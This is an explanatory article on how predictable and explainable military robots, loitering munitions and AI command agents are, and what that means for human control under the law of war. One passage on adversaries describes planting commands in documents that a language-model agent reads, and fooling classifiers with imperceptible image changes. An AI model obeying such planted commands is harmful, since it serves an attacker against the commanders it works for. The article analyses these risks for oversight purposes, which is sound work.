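# Explainability, predictability and the degree of human control over military robots

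## Military robots and the forms of human control

A military robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and carries out some tasks without a person directing each step. Engineers and defence ministries often call it a robotic and autonomous system. Military robots include unarmed vehicles that carry supplies, guns that shoot down incoming rockets, and drones that find and strike targets by themselves. Armed forces want them because they react faster than people, keep working when an enemy jams the radio, and can go where a commander would not send a soldier. These advantages also reduce human control, because a machine that acts in a fraction of a second, or out of radio contact, does so without anyone's approval at that moment.

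Governments, lawyers and engineers disagree about how much human control over military robots is enough. Many of them hold that the answer depends on the robot's predictability and explainability. Predictability is how well people can foresee what the robot will do. Explainability is how well a given person can get a correct and useful account of why it acted as it did.

### From sensing to striking

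Roboticists describe an autonomous machine as a closed loop of sensing, thinking and acting. Sensors take in information, software processes it, and the machine acts on the result without further human input. This description comes from *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war.

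In a weapon, the loop has four steps: sensing, identifying, selecting and engaging. A camera, heat sensor or radio receiver senses by taking a reading. Software identifies possible targets by comparing the reading with a stored description of the intended target, such as the shape and heat of a tank, then selects one of the objects that match. The weapon engages by firing or, if it is itself a flying bomb, by diving. People can carry out any of these steps themselves. An armed drone that flies its own route but waits for a distant pilot to choose the target is a robot, but not an autonomous weapon.

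An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks a target without further human intervention. On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts, in which states discuss these weapons in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted a similar characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons. It covers weapons and technological components operating together that can, without operator intervention, identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that this wording leaves unclear which parts of a large network of sensors and launchers belong to the weapon. The term itself is also disputed in Washington, and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on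 its meaning.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls a weapon's stored description of its target a target profile, and stresses that it describes a type of thing, never one particular thing. Whoever activates the weapon therefore does not know exactly which object it will strike, or when, or where. The technology can be very simple. A landmine's target profile is enough weight on its plate, and the ICRC counts mines as crude autonomous weapons. In 2017 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, 49 of these met its definition of an autonomous weapon. Another 50 recognised targets automatically but only advised a person, who decided whether to attack.

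Most existing autonomous weapons run on rule-based software. Programmers specify the conditions for firing, such as an object approaching above a certain speed on a path that will hit a ship. Someone with access to the rules can work out what the weapon will do with a given sensor reading. With machine learning, engineers instead train the program on many examples, often labelled by hand, and it adjusts a large set of internal numbers until its answers fit them. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, and it usually can't be worked out from the numbers afterwards. Some learning systems could also keep changing after launch. This particularly worries the ICRC because the weapon might then apply force in circumstances its user never foresaw.

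Armed forces have mostly limited autonomous weapons to attacking missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with an operator who could step in. The war in Ukraine is loosening these limits. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes ten autonomous drones that struck a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. According to Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, AI identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area, he said.

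In a second, less clear case, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on 6 July 2026, and its wreckage killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators who examined the remains of this drone and others say they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays reporting by The New York Times. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, adds that the drone carried an Nvidia minicomputer, a model not sold in Russia but available from resellers. Because the three people died in a crash, their deaths are poor evidence of how well the software tells one target from another, but they do suggest that autonomous attack has moved into a city.

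### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe human control by where a person stands in relation to the machine's loop. Williams and Scharre give the standard meanings in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume they edited for NATO. With a human in the loop, the machine does part of a task, then stops and waits for a person's input. With a human on the loop, it does the whole task while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, it does the whole task and nobody can intervene.

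Labels such as "out of the loop" are useful but too coarse, partly because they describe only the relation between person and machine, not how complex the machine is or what job it does. Williams and Scharre's volume compares a mine with a toaster. Both work by a simple mechanical switch, and the human is out of the loop once either has been set going, but nobody would regulate them the same way.

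A single machine can also have different labels for different functions. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, contrast precision-guided munitions, which move and trigger themselves but do not choose their targets, with a Samsung sentry gun that detects targets on its own but leaves movement and firing to people. Sometimes the label changes with the machine's settings. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) advertises its Mini Harpy, a small drone with a warhead, as both "Fully Autonomous" and "MITL" (man in the loop). Finer scales exist, some with ten levels, but they also tend to give one grade to a whole machine.

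More seriously, a label such as "in the loop" indicates that a person is present, but not what that person can achieve. Firlej and Taeihagh quote a US delegation to the Group of Governmental Experts, which said that an operator "reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever the machine recommends exercises little judgement, although that operator is in the loop by any definition. Someone on the loop may have no more control. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before their operators could deactivate the systems. According to the ICRC's 2019 report, a supervisor needs continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a working means of taking over or switching off the machine to intervene effectively. Even supervisors who have all of these may accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias.

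### Control before use and control during use

The term "out of the loop" wrongly suggests that people have no control, when people designed the weapon, tested it, chose what it should attack and decided where and when to turn it on. A better description distinguishes control before use from control during use. Before use, people exercise control through design, testing, the choice of targets, and limits on area, time and number of attacks. During use, they exercise it by approving, supervising, correcting or stopping what the machine does. The degree of control is how much people can shape and limit the machine's actions through both kinds of control together.

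Other authors classify control slightly differently. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of researchers cited in the ICRC's 2019 report, distinguishes control by design from control in use, and counts switching the weapon on as part of use. Here it counts as control before use, because it is the last thing a person does before the machine takes over. Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, such as the power to override the machine, from indirect control, which is well-founded trust that the machine will perform properly.

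People control the Counter-Rocket, Artillery, and Mortar system (C-RAM), an air-defence gun that protects military bases by shooting down incoming shells, both before and during its operation. A speaker at the expert meeting behind the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) explained that the system can detect, track, select and attack targets by itself. The commander decides when to activate it, monitors it and can stop it at any time. Much of the control comes before an attack. Operators keep the computer supplied with the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, which it uses to work out where it may fire. Rounds that miss self-destruct, and lawyers review the system periodically.

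Someone at the meeting asked whether the speed of such weapons leaves a person time to intervene. The reply was that C-RAM operates only for limited periods, which is a form of control before use, although the question was about control during use. The speaker may well have been right that short activations reduce the danger, but they do not give anyone more time to stop a mistaken shot. It still needs to be argued that limiting the hours of operation can substitute for time to intervene.

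### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, gives that argument its legal stakes. It places three main duties on those who attack.

Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may not attack soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to check that the target is what they think it is, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

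The ICRC argues in its 2026 position paper that a computer may do some of the technical work, but commanders and soldiers must judge whether an attack is lawful and must answer for that judgement. An officer who fires a shell at a chosen bridge can consider the target, the time and the people nearby, but an officer who activates an autonomous weapon does not yet know what it will strike. The ICRC concludes that this officer must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and for as long as it stays active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. This is feasible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small.

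Lawyers disagree on whether an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it or when the weapon selects a target. The ICRC argues that it begins at activation, because no human assessment can come later. If so, the law relies heavily on control before use. The duty to call off an attack is then hard to reconcile with this view, since it seems to assume that someone can still do so.

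### A munition that waits for a radar

An air-defence radar gives itself away by transmitting, so the crews of mobile missile batteries learned to switch theirs on only briefly, which left an attacker little time to find the radar and hit it. One remedy is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead and circles until it detects a target signature, in this case a particular pattern of radio emissions. The best-known example is IAI's Harpy. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) describes a "fully autonomous" weapon that searches for, identifies and attacks radars, and the company advertises that operators can launch it without prior intelligence on the target's location. Homing missiles such as the American HARM also attack air defences, but as Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* explains, a person directs a homing missile and it has only a short flight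 in which to find its target.

Suppose an enemy missile battery guards a valley. Its radar is somewhere inside a square twenty kilometres on a side, and the crew moves it often. A commander sends a loitering munition to circle over the square for two hours.

People made many decisions before the munition took off. Engineers chose which radio signatures count as a match and how close the match must be. Testers judged that the weapon worked well enough to issue. Before ordering the launch, the commander set the square search area and the two-hour limit, decided to send one munition rather than ten, and assessed what else in the valley transmits and who lives there.

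After that, in the version without a radio link, people decide nothing, including which radar the weapon strikes, when or where. The receiver picks up a signal and the software compares it with the stored signatures. If two sources match, the software picks one. The munition then dives. With a radio link, an operator could see what the munition had detected and approve the strike or call it off, but the enemy can jam the link.

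The three duties are not equally hard to meet in this case. Distinction is easiest with a target like this, because a military radar is military by its nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts such objects with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day and then returns to its ordinary route. The commander must still consider whether a civilian radar could emit a similar signal. Proportionality is harder to judge, because a radio signature doesn't show whether there is a farmhouse beside the antenna, and the crew may have parked there since the last photographs were taken. If there is no link to the munition, the commander can take precautions only before launch.

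Whether the commander may do without the link is a small part of a much larger dispute over whether people may supervise a machine less if they can foresee and understand what it will do. In that dispute, the treaty drafts of 2025 and 2026 also call for human judgement and control. The argument for doing without the link is that the radar's signature is distinctive, the valley is well mapped, and the people who launch the munition understand how it picks a target. Kokhanovskyy's remark about Bakhmut is a reason for caution, since a weapon that is sure to kill everyone in an area is, in one sense, perfectly predictable. But the argument is still serious, and it applies well beyond radars.

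## What it means for a machine's behaviour to be predictable

A machine's behaviour is predictable to the extent that people can foresee it. *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "predictability problem" for the difficulty of knowing, at the time of deployment, what an AI system will do. The problem covers correct results as well as mistakes, because software can reach outcomes that are "formally correct (but unwanted)". For example, a drone ordered to reach a village without showing up on radar might fly low through a hospital courtyard because the walls hide it. The software would have done its job, but the people who launched the drone would not have expected that route.

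A weapon can be dependable, follow fixed rules or do no harm without being predictable, although the word suggests all three in everyday speech.

### Reliability, determinism and safety

Reliability is how consistently a system performs its intended function under stated conditions, whereas predictability is how well people can foresee its behaviour, including its failures. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022), which deals with trust in autonomous systems, separates the two because failing could itself be predictable. For example, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, describe a program they built for a user study, which judges whether a restaurant review is favourable by adding up a score for each word. It gets some sentences wrong because it cannot handle negation, but anyone who knows the rule can work out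 which ones. Similarly, a fuze that never detonates below freezing is unreliable in winter, but a commander who knows about the fault can plan around it.

For weapons, the opposite combination, a predictable mechanism with unpredictable effects, is more dangerous. An anti-personnel mine may detonate every time something heavy enough presses on it, and the soldier who lays it knows this, but nobody knows who will step on it or when. According to the ICRC, this unpredictability led to indiscriminate effects in most places where armies used such mines, and then to the 1997 convention that prohibits them.

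A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input and internal state, but its user may still be unable to predict what it will do. A mine, for example, follows about the simplest rule a weapon could have, yet its user cannot foresee the outcome. Some official definitions nonetheless treat determinism as predictability. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares twelve definitions from states and international organisations. NATO's definition describes an automated system as following predetermined rules "to provide a predictable outcome", and an autonomous system as taking an "optimal but potentially unpredictable course of action".

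Deterministic software can be unpredictable to the people who built it. When engineers finish training an image-recognition network and freeze its internal numbers, the same picture will normally produce the same label every time, but this does little to help them predict the label for an untested picture. Testers cannot try every picture, since even for grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, the number of possible images has more than 24,000 digits. They also cannot assume that similar pictures will get similar labels. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that small changes to an input may produce "chaotic changes in output", and that there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how the network behaves. The paper contrasts such networks with "deterministic software", which is not quite right because a frozen network is usually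 deterministic too. The network is hard to predict because it has no rule short enough for a person to read and apply to a new case.

A robot can make some choices at random and still be predictable. A patrol robot might choose its route at random, so that infiltrators cannot time it, but never leave the fenced area. One of Schuff and colleagues' interviewees was willing to trust such a system, and called it "controlled random".

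Predictability differs from safety, which concerns harm. A predictable weapon may be certain to cause harm, while a cleaning robot that moves at random around an empty warehouse is unpredictable but endangers nobody. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility". This is probably true, but no weapon is 100% safe, even a predictable one. A commander needs to know which harmful outcomes remain possible and how likely each is.

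### Technical and operational predictability

The debate about military AI distinguishes two senses of predictability, and the mine is predictable in only one of them. Holland Michel (2020) examines the common demand that "AI should do what we expect it to do" in *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). Technical predictability is how well one can anticipate a system's output for a given kind of input. Operational predictability is how well one can anticipate what the system will do, and with what effects, in a real setting with real opponents.

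Holland Michel illustrates the difference with an autonomous drone that maps a network of tunnels. Even if the drone is exceptionally reliable and has a high degree of technical predictability, its operators cannot know exactly what it will do, because they do not know what it will meet. Holland Michel writes that all autonomous systems "exhibit a degree of inherent operational unpredictability", even when nothing fails. Better software would not remove the drone's unpredictability, because it comes from the tunnels, but a good map would remove some of it.

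The ICRC makes nearly the same distinction in different terms. It defines predictability in a narrow sense as knowledge of the process by which a system carries out its task, and in a broad sense as knowledge of the outcome of activating it in particular circumstances. The two sets of terms differ when applied to machine-learning software. Engineers who have shown a network ten thousand pictures of tanks may be able to say how often it will label similar pictures correctly, which gives them some technical predictability. But they may have no idea how the network arrives at its labels, and so lack predictability in the ICRC's narrow sense.

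The ICRC's examples include loitering munitions that search for radars. Such a weapon may always find its radar signature and attack nothing else, yet the ICRC calls it "highly unpredictable" in the broad sense because its user does not specify the particular target. An artillery officer does not know exactly where a shell will land either, but it falls near a point the officer chose, whereas the munition may strike anywhere in the search area. Still, operational unpredictability comes in degrees. The user knows far more about what the munition will strike if it circles over empty desert with a single radar than if it circles over a port, and calling it highly unpredictable in both cases hides this difference.

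### Who predicts, what they predict and how far ahead

Two people can differ greatly in how well they predict the same machine's actions. The engineer who wrote the target profile knows things that the launch crew does not, but a crew that has flown fifty missions over one valley may have knowledge that the engineer lacks.

Schuff and colleagues borrow a distinction from the theory of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something that one could find out, while aleatory uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing itself, which further observation does not reduce. For example, someone who understands a die perfectly still cannot predict the next roll. A commander with a new type of drone has mostly epistemic uncertainty, which trials and experience can reduce. In theory, Schuff and colleagues point out, a fully deterministic system becomes fully predictable to an observer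 who has seen it in every possible context, though in practice no observer has.

People are also poor at judging how well they can predict a machine. In the user study, Schuff and colleagues showed online workers 20 outputs of the review-rating program, asked them to predict its output for new sentences, and then asked how predictable it had seemed. In some versions, the researchers added random noise to the word scores. Two of the example sentences appeared twice, so an attentive participant could notice if the program gave different outputs for the same sentence. Noise made the participants' predictions worse, but they did not rate the program as less predictable. The experiment does not show how soldiers would do, because the noisy versions had only 25 participants each and rating restaurant reviews is very different from commanding a drone. But it gives some reason to distrust an operator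 who reports knowing what the machine will do.

An army wants its weapons to be predictable to its own troops and unpredictable to the enemy, and these aims conflict. If a drone always approaches from upwind, as its operators may know from the manual, the enemy can also learn this by watching.

Predictability also depends on what one is trying to predict. Anyone can predict that a chess program far stronger than they are will beat a beginner, even though they can't predict each of its moves. *Unpredictability of AI* argues that people can typically predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing its intermediate steps, just as they can predict a physical process without following every atom. With a weapon, one might want to predict a single act, the average result of many launches, or the range of effects that one launch could have. A ministry deciding whether to buy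 the weapon can learn a lot from averages, but an officer deciding whether a particular attack would cause excessive civilian harm needs to know the range, especially the worst outcomes.

A machine's behaviour is harder to predict further into the future. *Limits to prediction*, a text from Princeton University, uses the example of weather, where tiny differences in starting conditions tend to grow, so any imprecision in measuring the present limits long forecasts more than short ones. It is easy to say what a loitering munition will do in the next second, but its position in ninety minutes depends on every signal that diverts it in the meantime. This also affects supervision because, as the ICRC observes, a supervisor has to know how the system will function in the future to judge when to intervene.

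### Where unpredictability comes from

Machine-learning systems work best on data that resembles their training examples. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes systems that perform extremely well on such data but falter in new environments. It also contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in predictable and repeatable ways, with AI, whose failures can depend on context and are hard to anticipate. A worn bearing, for example, runs hot and noisy before it seizes, but an image-recognition network gives no such warning when the first snow falls. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists degraded performance in new environments among the risks already visible in deployed AI weapons.

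A machine usually behaves unpredictably because the examples it learned from do not match the conditions it meets. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) explains that if the examples do not represent the problem well, the function that the software has learned may not fit the real pattern and can give "totally unpredictable values". The mismatch is greater in war, because armies cannot collect data on a battle that has not happened yet. A system may also cope with each of snow, low sun and camouflage netting but fail when it meets all three, and Holland Michel notes that some failures arise only from a "very specific and unforeseeable set of interacting circumstances". In a summary of its research on data problems, UNIDIR (2021) calls such failures "known unknowns", which are inevitable but impossible to anticipate individually.

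Machines that keep learning after deployment are even harder to predict. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that learning machines might develop strategies that baffled their programmers. According to the Future of Life Institute, predicting what such a machine will do requires knowing both how machines of its type work and what that particular machine has learned, and its designers cannot control what it experiences after deployment. Some governments treat learning as a defining feature of autonomous weapons. China's 2018 definition, as Taddeo and Blanchard quote it, requires a device that can expand its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations". France said in 2016 that no lethal autonomous weapon existed. It reasoned that, because nobody can program every battlefield situation in advance, such a weapon would most likely have to teach itself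 and would therefore be unpredictable.

Taddeo and Blanchard object, with good reason, that definitions built around future machines draw attention away from the weapons that armed forces already have. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* stresses that even "frozen" systems, which stopped learning before use, can be unpredictable, so a state could renounce weapons that learn in the field and still buy an unpredictable one. A machine's past can also affect its behaviour without any learning. In recurrent models, the output depends on an internal state as well as the current input, so the same picture may produce a different response depending on what came before it.

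AI agents combine several of these problems. An agent is a program built around a large learned model, often a language model, that plans a task, uses other software to carry it out and keeps a memory of what it has done. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched an agent capability, Agent Network, to scan intelligence and present commanders with options. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) explains why the behaviour of such agents is hard to predict. Language models can give substantially different answers to the same request, even under settings that users expect to be deterministic. In an agent each step shapes the next, so a small early difference can change the whole course of action. Two headquarters could give the same planning system an identical problem and receive different plans, even if neither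 made a mistake. An agent's memory can also change its behaviour while the underlying model and its version number stay the same.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) goes further and calls the outputs of language models "inherently unpredictable", though it accepts that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. The more cautious position of Richard and colleagues seems better. They doubt broad assurances about what an agent will do, but think narrower ones may become possible as methods mature, such as assurances about how much its plans vary from run to run or how it behaves within a tightly bounded mission. They studied command software, relying mainly on published research and running no experiments. Applying their conclusions to robots is therefore an extrapolation, but a robot directed by a large learned model would presumably show the same variation, and uncertain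 sensors and terrain would add to it.

An enemy deliberately looks for unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have shown that changes to an image too slight for a person to see can make a classifier mislabel it with high confidence, and there are far too many possible changes to test them all. Much cruder deception can also work. An enemy who knows which signature a loitering munition seeks could put a cheap transmitter with that signature in an empty field to waste the munition, or beside a school to discredit whoever launched it. This trick works because the munition has high technical predictability and does exactly what its designers intended. Agents that use a language model are also vulnerable because the model may treat text it retrieves as an instruction. Richard and colleagues warn that someone can plant commands in a document that an agent is likely to read, and that checking the document's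 format will not reveal them. Past experience is an uncertain guide to all these attacks, since an opponent who finds that a trick has stopped working will try another.

Machines can also make one another unpredictable. Suppose two hostile armies post automatic guns along a border, and each gun returns fire when it detects a shot. Each army fully understands its own gun's rule but doesn't know the other's, so one false alarm could start an exchange of fire that neither intended. Richard and colleagues describe a similar effect among agents, where some behaviour emerges only when the parts work together and is hard to trace to any one of them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Paul Scharre, co-editor of the NATO volume on autonomy, compares the problem to financial markets, where trading programs act within milliseconds, too fast for people to intervene, and there have been sudden "flash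 crashes". Scharre asks whether there could be a "flash war". The analogy with share prices cannot settle that question, but a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone at once, and no one can stop all sides fighting in the same way on a battlefield.

### The radar search in numbers

How long a mission lasts and how large an area it covers also affect how much people can foresee. Norway's 2017 definition of fully autonomous weapons, one of the twelve that Taddeo and Blanchard compare, excludes highly automatic weapons that already operate within "tightly constrained spatial and temporal limits".

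Take again the loitering munition that hunts the radar of an enemy missile battery. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that civilian transmitters resembling the target are scattered at random, an average of 0.2 per 100 square kilometres, and that the software wrongly matches each one 2% of the time. Suppose also that the commander sends enough munitions to search the whole area and strike everything the software matches. The average number of wrong attacks, m, is the average number of look-alikes in the area multiplied by 0.02. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − e^(−m), where e is about 2.718.

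| Search area (square kilometres) | Average number of look-alikes | Average number of wrong attacks (m) | Chance of at least one wrong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 400 (the valley) | 0.8 | 0.016 | 1.6% |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.1 | 9.5% |

The machine's technical predictability is the same in every row, since it always mistakes one look-alike in fifty. But the outcome of the mission becomes harder to foresee as the area grows. Over 100 square kilometres the commander can almost rule out a wrong attack, while over 2,500 the chance of one is nearly one in ten. More time in the air has a similar effect if transmitters come and go, because a munition that circles for longer will meet ships and vehicles that were not there when it took off.

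However, a machine's behaviour can be predictable even when the chance of error is high. Over 250,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of the United Kingdom, there would be ten wrong attacks on average, and the commander could be practically certain of at least one. The mission would be indefensible even though this part of the forecast was very reliable. The commander would still not know where the wrong attacks would occur.

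It also matters whether a prediction concerns one act or an average over many. An officer who launches a single search of the valley can be 98.4% confident that no wrong attack will follow. A ministry that plans a hundred such searches should expect one or two wrong attacks, with about an 80% chance of at least one.

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. Suppose instead that every look-alike is the same model of civilian radar, and that there is a 2% chance that the software confuses this model with the target. It will then mistake all of them or none. Over 2,500 square kilometres, the chance of any wrong attack falls from 9.5% to about 2%, but if the confusion occurs, there will be about five wrong attacks. The average number of wrong attacks is 0.1 in both cases. Richard and colleagues warn more generally that when errors are linked, an estimate of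 the average can remain usable while the estimate of the uncertainty around it is too small.

The 2% error rate is itself a forecast, since it would come from trials with a sample of transmitters, and the ones in the valley may be different. If the true rate there were 10%, the chance of at least one wrong attack over 2,500 square kilometres would be 39%. Of the three numbers in the calculation, the commander sets only the area. The number of look-alikes depends on who lives and works there, and the error rate depends partly on the enemy, who could make a military radar transmit more like a civilian one.

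## What it means for a machine's behaviour to be explainable

A machine's behaviour is explainable to the extent that a given person can get a correct and useful account of why it occurs. A commander who knows that a loitering munition mistakes one look-alike transmitter in fifty for its target can forecast how often it will go wrong, even without such an account.

An explanation of a machine's behaviour must be correct, not just plausible. It must also suit its audience. A printout of a network's millions of internal numbers would be correct, but nobody could use it. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) defines explainability as reasoning about a system, in the light of background knowledge and a particular context, that produces understanding in a selected group of people. A claim that a drone is explainable is therefore incomplete without a stated audience.

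*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. A munition might strike the right radar while its display gives the operator a false reason for the choice, or strike the wrong radar and leave an accurate log of what caused the error. An explanation is called faithful if it reports what actually produced the behaviour, whether or not the behaviour was correct.

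### Interpretability, transparency and other neighbours

Interpretability is the degree to which people can follow a system's inner workings directly. A one-page list of firing rules is interpretable, but a large trained network is not. *Managing Expectations* (Mohan, 2022) describes two approaches to explainability. "Ante-hoc" methods use a model simple enough for people to follow from the start, while "post-hoc" methods add a second model to explain the output of an opaque one. A system that nobody can interpret may therefore still be explainable to some extent, if the added explanation is faithful.

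Understandability is broader than explainability, since people can come to understand a machine through training and long use as well as through explanations. Transparency is the availability of information. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, towards a military's own operators, from external transparency, towards other governments and outsiders. An army can offer plenty of one kind and none of the other. Traceability is the availability of records that let others reconstruct what a system and its users did. A log may show that a munition matched a signal at 14:07 and dived eleven seconds later without showing why the signal matched.

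Official documents often don't distinguish between these terms. NATO's "Explainability and Traceability" principle for military AI requires applications to be "appropriately understandable and transparent", using four terms for one requirement. Marijan finds that international debates use "transparency" to cover explainability, interpretability and even predictability. NIST has changed its usage. Its *Draft Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021) ties explainability to whether people can easily understand a model's operations, and interpretability to whether its output helps them make a meaningful decision. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a later framework for managing AI risks, transparency concerns "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why". The "why" question central to explainability as defined above therefore falls under interpretability in NIST's current scheme.

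This matters when someone has to check compliance. NATO's principle mentions "review methodologies, sources, and procedures". A supplier could provide all of these, plus a complete flight log, without being able to explain any attack.

### One decision or the whole system

An explanation can cover one decision ("The munition dived at this transmitter because its frequency and pulse interval fell within the stored ranges") or the whole system ("The munition attacks any transmitter whose frequency and pulse interval fall within these ranges"). If the rules are fixed, anyone who has the explanation of the system can work out the explanation of each decision, as Phillips and colleagues point out for models that people can read directly.

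Explaining one decision by a trained network does not explain how the network behaves in general. An engineer may establish that a network labelled one photograph "tank" because of the turret, but if the next tank's turret is under a net, the network may rely on the tracks or the mud around them. Explanations of a whole network exist, but they are usually simplified models that approximate it, and they can be wrong about an important case.

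A robot also does more than classify. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI* separates research on explaining the outputs of opaque learning algorithms from research on robots that explain their actions in terms of goals and reasons. Explaining a bad attack may require both. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and Van Engers (2021) warn against looking only at the software that selects targets, because the programs that manage position, fuel and communication can determine the input it receives. If a munition low on fuel cut short its search and accepted a doubtful match, an explanation of the match alone would leave out the effect of the low fuel.

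How useful an explanation is depends partly on when it is given. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, argues that explanations have "zero value" during an unsupervised mission because nobody is there to read them. Wood also doubts that they help before such a mission, because nobody knows the exact angle, light and temperature at which an opaque system will encounter each object. A list of everything that might affect the system would therefore be either too long to use or too short to be representative. This argument is convincing for explanations of single decisions, but less so for an account of the whole system. For a rule-based munition, such an account might fit on one page and be the most useful thing its commander reads before launch. After a mission, there is time to study detailed explanations, and Wood agrees that they then help engineers find faults.

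### One wrong attack and four people who need it explained

Suppose the munition over the valley dives on a civilian weather radar and kills a technician. This version has a radio link, and the operator had about ten seconds to call off the attack. The software had matched the radar's frequency and pulse interval but did not use the antenna's rotation speed, which would have shown that this was a weather radar.

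A tester could have used that last fact months earlier. To decide what to test next, testers need an account of the whole system that is detailed enough to show which features the system relies on and which it ignores. In this case, they would have tested it against every civilian radar with a similar pulse interval. Such an account can be long and full of jargon.

The commander needed a much shorter explanation before launch, namely that the munition may attack weather radars. Article 36, a group that campaigns for limits on weapons, holds that a commander must know what falls within a weapon's target profile, including objects that nobody intends to hit. Marijan asks whether the commander must also understand how each node of the system is connected. The commander surely didn't need to for this decision. Knowing about the radars would have prepared the commander better than knowing the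 network's structure.

An operator with ten seconds to decide can read little more than a line on a screen. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a tornado warning, which includes very little of the forecasters' reasoning but is brief enough for people to act on. "Frequency and pulse match; antenna rotation not checked" might have been enough here, if the operator's training had covered what rotation reveals. "Match: 94%" would not have been, because it gives no reason to doubt the match. Wood similarly observes that a short explanation may leave out the very factor that the machine got wrong, while a full one takes longer to read than combat allows.

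An investigator has weeks, but the munition's memory was destroyed when it exploded, so the investigator depends on whatever it transmitted beforehand. This is why traceability matters even to people who care only about explanations. If the software did not change in flight, the investigator can also play the weather radar's signal to an identical copy, see whether it produces the same match, and vary one feature at a time until it no longer does. The investigator still needs to work quickly because, as Kwik and Van Engers note, other units may be using identical systems with the same fault. The investigator must also find out what the people involved knew, since an account of the software explains the match but not why nobody told the commander about weather radars.

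Some official aims already reflect these differences. According to Mohan, the Swedish Defence Research Agency began research in 2020 to help military users form a mental picture of how AI systems work, specialists learn from the systems' hidden tactics, and developers find bugs before deployment. In *The UK's AI Principles*, the UK Ministry of Defence accepts that some machine learning is difficult to explain fully. It asks for audits of "either the systems or their outputs", to a level that satisfies those formally responsible. An audit of outputs would have shown that the munition confuses weather radars with its target, but not necessarily why.

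### Whether the two properties are independent

In a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel says military AI should both do what people expect and do so "for intelligible reasons". *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) likewise lists unpredictability and lack of transparency as separate risks. If predictability and explainability are separate properties, there should be machines with only one, both or neither.

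| | Explainable | Hard to explain |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | Ship defence gun with fixed rules | Heavily tested image classifier in a narrow setting |
| **Hard to predict** | Swarm of drones with simple, known rules | System that retrains itself in the field |

The easiest case is the close-in weapon, a gun that protects a ship from missiles. Wood describes these guns as judging threats mainly by speed and heading. A sailor who knows the thresholds can predict which radar tracks will make the gun fire and explain afterwards why it did. This doesn't make the gun safe, because it would also fire at a friendly aircraft that flew at the ship like a missile, and the sailor could predict and explain that too.

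Suppose the classifier is a trained network that uses a camera above one desert road to sort passing vehicles into tanks and lorries. Testers have run it for a year and found that it is right 99.5% of the time, with most of the errors at dusk. They can forecast next month's errors quite well without being able to explain any of them. *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* (Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr, 2026) describes machine-learning errors as nonsensical to a human observer but predictable given how such models work. However, testers can mainly predict the pattern of errors, not which lorry will next be mistaken for a tank.

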